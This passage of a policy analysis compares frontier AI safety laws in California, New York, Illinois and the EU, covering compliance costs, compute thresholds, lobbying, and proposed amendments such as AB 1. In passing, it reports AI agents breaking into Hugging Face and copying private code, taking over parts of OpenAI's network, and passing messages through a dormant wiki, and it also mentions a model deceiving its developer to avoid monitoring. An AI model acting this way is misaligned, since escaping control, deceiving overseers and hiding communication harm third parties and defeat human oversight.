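*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites a much higher figure for the EU AI Act, 17% of development costs, and Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) uses the same percentage in an argument about American state laws. The figure comes from work on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which face different requirements. For a $300 million training program, 17% would be $51 million, about 36 times The Future Society's highest total.

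### Delays, secrets and diverted effort

A short delay can cost more than all of this paperwork. If a company expects a new model to earn $10 billion a year, a two-week delay postpones about $385 million in sales. The company would recover some of that later, but it might lose customers to competitors in the meantime.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11% of them came out later than in the United States or not at all, compared with 7% in the UK. Regulation, mostly data protection law, was probably the main reason in 56 of the 68 cases. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, and no public release came late to Europe in the first five months of 2026. However, the AI Office could not enforce the Act's rules on these models until August 2026,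 so the dataset ends too early to show whether the Act delays releases once it is enforced.

The American laws don't make companies wait for approval, so they should delay a release only if the company hasn't finished its documents. The EU Code could delay a release for longer because, according to METR, it recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, though the developer can do other work during that time.

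Companies can't easily estimate what it would cost them if their secrets were exposed. SB 53's redaction rules and its exemption from California's public records law protect those secrets from competitors but not from hackers. LexBlog notes that the exemption also covers risk assessments. The EU collects material that is more sensitive, since a model report under the Code must describe the model's architecture and safeguards.

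Complying with all three state laws takes less than three times the work of complying with one. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the laws as a coherent regime, and a developer can write one framework, add the detail New York requires, and publish it for all three states. All three laws also let companies meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if one is ever created, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. The requirements that companies must handle separately are mainly incident reports, the Illinois audit, and fees. Illinois also requires large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement, and can fine them $1,000 for each day they operate a frontier model without one.

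Compliance may affect safety most by taking up the time of a few specialists. A developer with billions in revenue can afford five more salaries but may not find five more people who can test whether a model helps with bioweapons. If it moves five people from a 30-person safety team to compliance for four months, the team loses about 6% of its working year. But The Future Society estimates that, for the largest models, three-quarters of compliance spending goes to tests, which are safety work. The concern about lost time applies more to the other compliance work and to SB 53's summaries of risks from internal use. Companies normally file these summaries every three months, even if nothing has changed, and the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that they could bury useful information unless officials analyze them.

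### Three companies

California uses a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to identify powerful models and a revenue threshold of $500 million to identify companies that can afford the full set of duties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators first proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, then raised it in response to opponents' concerns. The EU has no revenue threshold for these duties.

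**A large laboratory.** OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualized revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. A company of that size that trains models above 10²⁶ FLOP must meet all of California's and the EU's requirements. If it released four such models a year, compliance would cost about $5.7 million by The Future Society's highest figure, counting one euro as one dollar. Complying in three states would add $3.4 million at the top of Rinehart's range. The total of roughly $9 million is 0.05% of revenue.

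A startup could have raised $2 billion, trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and earned $20 million last year. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is close to this example. It reached a reported valuation of $32 billion in 2025 before releasing a product, though how much computation it uses is not public.

In California the startup would have to report critical safety incidents, publish a short model report and follow the whistleblower rules. It would not need a safety framework or a summary of its risk assessments, and the state could not fine it under SB 53 even if it hid an incident. Shadid (2025), in *Will California's New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?*, calls this a loophole for risky experiments. New York's original bill would have partly closed it by counting a company as large once it had spent $100 million on computation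 (DLA Piper, 2025). SB 53 also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a startup whose sales jumped to $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

The same startup would owe the full set of duties in the EU if it offered the model there. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, it might have to notify the Commission before training had finished. Compliance for one model would cost €1.41 million, which is 7% of the startup's annual revenue but 0.07% of the money it had raised. The maximum fine would be €15 million, or three-quarters of its annual revenue.

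**A firm that builds cheaply or adapts another's model.** The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A standard rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers by six:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet the model competed with leading American ones when it came out in December 2024. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, asks whether the Commission can keep relying on FLOP after such cases. It also points out the opposite problem, that some models exceed the EU's threshold despite being much smaller than the best-known ones.

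A company that adapts someone else's model will usually have even fewer obligations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that businesses which only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers. The position of companies that retrain a model is less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the American laws count the compute used for fine-tuning and other modifications together with the compute used for the original training. On a literal reading, a small firm might become a frontier developer by retraining an open model whose original training already exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

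The Commission's guidelines use a clearer test. A company generally takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Removing a model's refusals to help with weapons can take a tiny fraction of that, so a company may make a model much more dangerous without taking on new duties.

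### Models that the thresholds could miss

Training a model to a given level of ability takes less and less computation. The Reason Foundation writes that the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would need half as much by May 2027 and a tenth as much by mid-2030. A fixed compute threshold would eventually exclude models as capable as those that worried legislators in 2025.

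A fixed compute threshold would also cover more and more ordinary models, because developers keep using more computation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected total spending on computation and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. In April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10²⁵ FLOP and two were above 10²⁶. By the end of 2028, the paper projected 165 models above 10²⁵ (90% range 103–306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45–148). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cover fewer routine models but exempt more of the efficient ones.

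SB 53 counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers) after a model's initial training. It doesn't count the computation a finished model uses to produce longer reasoning or to work in a team of agents. It also doesn't expressly count the training of a larger "teacher" model whose answers a company uses to train a smaller one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports other scholars' objection that FLOP thresholds encourage developers to stay under them without making their models less dangerous.

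The best argument for using FLOP is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training, while nobody knows in advance whether the model will be good at biology. Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and found it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But one competitor's enormous training run could release other companies from their duties, and a company might not know the threshold until after it had trained its model.

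The EU handles efficient models better than California because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises the question of how the AI Office would spread its limited resources if many more models mattered. Even if the office had to prioritize some models over others, the EU would still be in a better position than California. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that officials everywhere rely on figures that developers report themselves.

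### What section 404 cost and achieved

The best-measured precedent for such rules is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It requires managers of public companies to assess their *internal controls*, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also check those controls. AI companies that publish a framework and then pay for an Illinois audit will follow a similar process.

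Early cost estimates were far too low. In 2003 the SEC expected companies to spend an average of about $91,000 a year each, not counting the outside auditor. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, then surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion and found that the first year had cost them an average of $4.36 million each, including auditors. Costs later fell as companies gained experience and regulators loosened the auditing standard. A 2009 SEC study reported that the average for companies with an outside audit had dropped from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after reforms in 2007.

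The burden was heaviest for small companies. The US Government Accountability Office (2006) found that companies worth up to $75 million paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth over $1 billion. Part of that gap existed before section 404, because every audit has fixed costs. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Peter Iliev (2010) isolated the law's effect by comparing companies just above and below the $75 million threshold that determined which had to comply first. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees and led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but on balance it reduced small companies' market value.

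Some companies seem to have stayed small to avoid the rule. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies below the size threshold invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports the same worry about SB 53, that developers might limit training to 10²⁶ FLOP or restructure to keep revenue under $500 million. Staying small to avoid the rules seems less likely in AI. A company with $499 million in revenue would be giving up growth to avoid a cost of perhaps $2 million or $3 million, and restructuring would be less effective because SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue.

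Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies from the outside audit in 2010. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them did not disclose that their controls were weak, and because they did not fix those controls, their later earnings were an estimated $719 million lower. The lack of disclosure also delayed an estimated $935 million fall in their total market value.

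An Illinois audit costing $4.36 million would take 0.02% of revenue from a developer with $20 billion in revenue and 0.9% from one that had just passed $500 million. That difference supports sparing smaller companies the full procedure. But doing so is riskier for the public with AI developers than with public companies. A small public company can lose only its own investors' and creditors' money, while a small developer's model can also harm people with no financial stake in the developer.

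### The claim that the rules protect incumbents

The economic argument for this claim is that compliance has large fixed costs, which burden small competitors more, so an established company may welcome a rule that hurts it less than it hurts them. OpenAI gave critics an example in August 2026, when it asked California to require monitoring during development and stronger cybersecurity, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that similar safeguards had caused OpenAI "great cost and delays to frontier research". The technology executive Darren Kimura told him that competitors may be less able to absorb such costs.

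The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is evidence that this can happen. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* cites research linking the law to fewer new apps and more concentrated markets. One such study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel (2022), found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half.

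The GDPR applies to a two-person app company, while SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so SB 53 currently puts incumbents at a slight disadvantage. The main barrier to entry is the price of computing power. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, so a startup that can train a frontier model can also afford a model report. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills impose costs far above their local benefits. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, but their argument applies poorly to SB 53, which exempts most of those startups from most of its duties.

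The claim is stronger for future rules and for the EU, where a startup with no revenue owes the same duties as Google. The security measures OpenAI wants could cost far more than a framework, and without a revenue threshold, requiring them could stop a small laboratory from training a model. The requirement might still be justified if the laboratory could not otherwise contain the model, since a rule that benefits OpenAI can also be one the public needs.

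### The claim that legal exposure reduces disclosure

Companies often disclose less when they can be sued over what they say. In 1995 Congress gave American companies more protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson, 2001) found that more companies issued forecasts after the change, and issued them more often. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies provided less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures.

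Liability can also encourage disclosure. *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Douglas Skinner, 1994) found that companies often announced poor earnings early, and argued that they did so partly because investors could sue them for withholding bad news. SB 53 creates a similar incentive by penalizing large developers that hide a critical safety incident.

There is stronger evidence that transparency laws discourage AI companies from making promises than from disclosing facts. Anthropic and OpenAI both left their more ambitious policies out of the frameworks they wrote for SB 53. The law's good-faith exception covers false statements but not broken commitments, so a company risks more by making a precise promise than by publishing a precise test result.

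OpenAI's and Meta's scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell before SB 53 took effect, which suggests that factual disclosure was already shrinking. Some voluntary disclosure grew in the law's first year, including OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in and the access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside assessors.

California's lawsuit will be a harder test, because the state is using OpenAI's own count of its losses of control against it, and other developers' lawyers will have noticed. If the next company whose model escapes publishes two paragraphs instead of a timeline like OpenAI's, the chill on disclosure will have extended to facts as well, though California could still demand the details in court.

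## How the details are negotiated and revised

Several of SB 53's weakest points come from amendments made in the last weeks before it passed. In July 2025 the bill still required independent audits, protected contractors who reported dangers and allowed fines of up to $10 million. By 5 September, legislators had removed the audit requirement and the protections for contractors, and had lowered the maximum fine to $1 million. Governor Newsom signed the amended bill on 29 September.

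### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated what developers do as well as what they publish. They would have had to adopt safety measures before training a large model, keep the ability to shut it down completely, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused a death, property damage or an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have owed 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense.

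Senator Scott Wiener had already softened the bill before the veto, partly at Anthropic's request. Anthropic wrote to legislators in 2024 that a young field needed "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement", and objected to a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. In August, Wiener dropped the division and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the government with civil ones, according to Fortune (2024). The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It still disliked a provision letting another agency set binding requirements for auditors, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for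 New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill did not rest on enough evidence, and that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a working group for advice, and it proposed the "trust but verify" approach in its June 2025 report. SB 53 had begun that year as a shorter bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency duties on 9 July, before the September amendments.

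| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yes | From 2030 | None |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Liability when a model causes harm | Yes | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, for fewer kinds of incident |
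| Contractors who report dangers | Protected, if they worked on critical risks | Protected | Not protected |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | No revenue test | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change which companies the law covers | A state board | The Attorney General | The legislature |

The change to incident reports mattered most. SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own, in ways no user had requested, as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. SB 53 started with a narrower list, and in September legislators limited some items to events that cause actual harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doesn't specify which items changed, so the July text might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. SB 1047's wording would have fitted the break-in much better.

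### Who asked for the changes

The committee says only that the September cuts were made "to address opposition concerns" and doesn't attribute any of them to a particular company or association. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the law as weakened after lobbying by the tech industry. That fairly describes which side gained, but the public record isn't detailed enough to match each deletion to a lobbyist.

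There is better evidence of what the industry wanted and didn't get. After the September amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still opposed the bill unless legislators made further changes. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry, and called the quarterly summaries of internal risks unnecessary, but legislators refused all three requests.

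The same associations complained that the bill exempted small developers of dangerous models. They could quote the governor's own working group of experts, because Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on company size and given DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. Legislators had nevertheless just raised the revenue threshold fivefold. The working group had also stressed independent evaluation and recommended protecting contractors. The final law departs from its advice on at least these three points, although the committee presents the bill as carrying out that advice.

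The final amendments also moved quickly. On 11 September, the committee warned that some organizations might not have had time to update their positions, because the text had gone into print late the week before.

### Lobbying over the European Code of Practice

In Europe, companies lobbied over how to carry out an existing law. The AI Act left the details of risk management to the Code of Practice. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote the Code in several drafts between late 2024 and July 2025, and about 1,000 people and organizations took part in the process.

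AI developers had more access to the drafters than most other participants did. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that developers attended separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while most civil society groups and small companies were limited to large online meetings and written comments. The Commission had a practical reason to consult developers separately, since they would have to follow the Code and knew most about the tests it describes. But the workshops also gave developers an early view of the arguments and more chances to respond.

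Some of the text moved in the direction developers wanted. The third draft, in March 2025, removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks every signatory must assess and listed it as one to consider. The US government also wrote to the Commission that spring to oppose the Code. Yet the final version kept outside evaluation and a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, both stronger than anything in SB 53.

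The difference in setting probably explains part of this. Opponents in California could ask legislators to delete a duty, and they succeeded in getting the one on audits removed. In Brussels, the duties to assess risks and report serious incidents were already in the Act, so lobbyists could only argue over how demanding the Code should make them. A company that refused to sign the Code, as Meta did, would still be bound by the Act. The AI Office can also have the Code revised without asking the European Parliament for a new law.

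### What California's agencies can decide

SB 53 leaves much less for officials to decide. The statute sets the computation and revenue thresholds, the number of deaths that makes a risk catastrophic, the list of reportable incidents, the deadlines, the maximum fine and the definition of a covered employee. Correcting a mistake in any of these requires a new bill.

An earlier version of California's AI safety bill would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers. In the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes once a year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* calls this change notable. Cal OES can design the reporting forms and name federal rules that companies may follow instead, but it can't add new kinds of incidents to the list of those that must be reported.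 Elected legislators have a good claim to decide which companies the law should cover, but they meet on a fixed calendar, while AI developers release new models every few months.

The Carnegie guide to SB 53, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published in November 2026, puts three early choices to the state:

- which companies the rules should cover;
- how detailed safety frameworks should be;
- how officials should triage information about incidents, meaning how they sort it by urgency and decide what to examine.

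Only the last of these is largely up to an agency. Cal OES could, for example, send every report of a model evading its developer to a technical specialist within a day and leave minor ones for a monthly review. The Department of Technology can only advise on coverage. On detail, the Attorney General can press companies to explain vague passages and can sue over a framework that skips a required topic, but SB 53 does not let the office set a standard for how specific a threshold must be.

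Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. Agencies can't do much about either under the current text, so in practice Carnegie's advice on these points is for the legislature.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

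OpenAI published its request for a stronger SB 53 on 21 August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes the company as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI asked for two:

1. Developers should have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while the models are still in training or evaluation.
2. Developers should have stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around internal controls.

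OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement on SB 53 because an incident would count even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify because the agents copied private code.

Other incidents from 2026 would be harder to fit under OpenAI's proposed definition. The agents that took over parts of OpenAI's own network did not attack a third party in doing so. Those that passed messages through a dormant German wiki apparently took nothing confidential. A model that deceived its developer to avoid monitoring would not qualify until it threatened someone else's systems. The definition matched the incident that was already well known. Laws are often amended this way after an accident, and such amendments tend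 not to cover the next one.

### What the legislature and the governor did next

OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature finished its work for the year. The legislature did not fix SB 53's list of incidents, though it passed many AI bills on subjects from chatbots to automated firing decisions. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) summarizes those bills.

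Its main contribution to frontier safety was SB 813, the law on independent verification organizations, which the Assembly approved 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The bill seems to have been narrowed before it became law. At a July hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) considered it under the title "California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission", but the final law's title mentions only the verification organizations. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405, which created the auditor registry, requires a frontier developer to let outsiders inspect it.

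In an executive order on 18 September, Newsom told agencies to carry out the two new laws faster and asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including ways to shut down a dangerous model. An executive order can direct state agencies but can't rewrite SB 53.

The recommendations came out two months later, on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. LAist focused on the shutdown power in its headline, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

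Much of this resembles SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, which also provided for safety measures before training, outside checks and a way to shut models down. *California's SB 53*, a 2025 guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists all of these among the controversial provisions that SB 53 left out, and notes that critics considered the shutdown requirement technically infeasible. The new plan goes further than SB 1047 by letting the state itself give the order.

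### AB 1

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 to amend SB 53. Its sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta's department and two of the groups that sponsored SB 53, Encode and Secure AI Project. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Bauer-Kahan, 2026) justifies the bill on the grounds that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold for a report, so the public has had to rely on what companies chose to disclose. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text, AB 1 would lower the computation threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

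| Problem with SB 53 | What AB 1 would change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most incidents count only if they cause harm | Covers loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 | A company may not notice an incident or recognize what it is |
| Companies have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour if life is in imminent danger | First reports may contain little |
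| A rich startup with few sales escapes most duties | A developer is "large" if it spends over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development | The state needs reliable spending figures from private companies |
| Efficient models can stay below 10²⁶ FLOP | Threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | A model as efficient as DeepSeek's V3 would still escape |
| Nobody has to check a company's claims | Evaluators assigned by the state work inside large developers | There are few qualified evaluators |
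| Cal OES can't intervene in an incident | Cal OES can issue emergency orders | Officials must understand the incident in time |

The new definition of a large developer would apply the full set of duties to companies like the startup with $2 billion in funding and $20 million in revenue, if they spent enough on research. It would also address part of the industry associations' 2025 complaint.

State-assigned evaluators address the problem that the pollution audits in Gujarat exposed, because developers would no longer choose who checks them. The evaluators would also be harder to remove than METR's staff at Anthropic, who are there by agreement. Whether they stay independent will depend on who pays them and whether the state can replace them if they become too friendly with the developers.

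If the new definition had covered the activity behind OpenAI's internal alert of 27 June, and OpenAI had recognized it as an incident, Cal OES would have received a report the next day, and AB 1 would have given it the power to order the company to contain the problem. But the reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, so it doesn't start while employees believe there isn't one.

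Bauer-Kahan's summary also promises stronger whistleblower protections, without saying whether contractors would get back the coverage they lost in September 2025.

Some other bills are more radical than AB 1. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the session's first day, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, would require monthly reports on how frontier developers divide their computing power between safety and new capabilities, and would limit how much they can spend on self-improving AI. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta supports Becker's bill too. These bills may help AB 1 by making it look moderate, but they could also compete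 with it for votes and attention.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But an ordinary California bill that passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. Unless two-thirds of legislators vote for AB 1 to take effect immediately, SB 53's current definition of an incident will have been in force for two years by then.

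### Anthropic's draft and federal pre-emption

Congress could make all of this irrelevant by overriding state law with federal law, which is called *pre-emption*. A September 2025 amendment to SB 53 similarly pre-empts local rules by barring California's local governments from regulating frontier models.

Attempts to pre-empt state AI laws have so far failed in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing such laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't cancel a state law by itself. A year later, White wrote that Congress seemed unable to agree on how to balance safety and innovation.

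In October 2026, Politico obtained and published a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which had supported SB 53. The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*). These are the subjects of SB 53 and of most of AB 1. The draft would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

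In return, the federal government could stop the release or use of a model, which no state can do. This power would be hard to use because the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale of SB 53's catastrophic risks, from one of three causes. No other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have to warn the department of an imminent risk within 72 hours, but developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

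Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that the draft let evaluators certify themselves and made models much harder to block. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that its wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

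A single federal law has a reasonable case behind it, since developers would file one incident report and a federal agency could hire more experts than three states. But a definition written for one purpose can work badly when legislators reuse it for another. California chose thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage to decide which risks companies must write about. Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers to decide when the government may stop a model, and thresholds that high could mean waiting until a disaster is close.

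### A base to build on, or a ceiling

Supporters of SB 53 argued that a modest law was worth passing because legislators could strengthen it as they learned more. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still take this view, calling SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. Critics feared that other governments would copy a weak law, and that passing one would use up the political will for a better one. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in November 2025 that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard, partly because no agency can update it.

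Events in California favor the supporters. Within 15 months of SB 53's signing, the governor who vetoed SB 1047 had endorsed much of that bill's content, OpenAI had asked for tougher rules, and Bauer-Kahan had introduced a detailed bill to fix SB 53. That bill was easier to write because of SB 53: Cal OES already received reports, companies already had frameworks, and legislators could point to a specific definition that had failed. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been, and that a bill like SB 27 would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier.

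But SB 53 supplied little of the evidence that changed people's minds. The state's first yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1. Legislators learned about the escapes from victims, journalists and companies' voluntary statements. A serious enough incident might have produced a stronger bill even if California had passed nothing in 2025.

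The critics have better evidence from other states. When New York adopted California's text, it gave up fines of up to $30 million, a broader definition of an incident, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Without SB 53 to copy, Governor Hochul might have negotiated a stronger law or vetoed the bill. Illinois is evidence against the critics, because it took most of California's wording and added the independent audits that California had deleted.

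Political will doesn't seem to have run out in California, where the lopsided vote for SB 813 came less than a year after SB 53 became law. But no stronger version of SB 53 has passed yet. The developers that supported a disclosure law may resist one that puts state evaluators in their offices, and several of the endorsements Mowshowitz lists come from individual employees of AI companies, not from the companies. If AB 1 loses its audits and incident definition in the last weeks of the 2027 session, as SB 53 did in 2025, the critics will have been right about California too.
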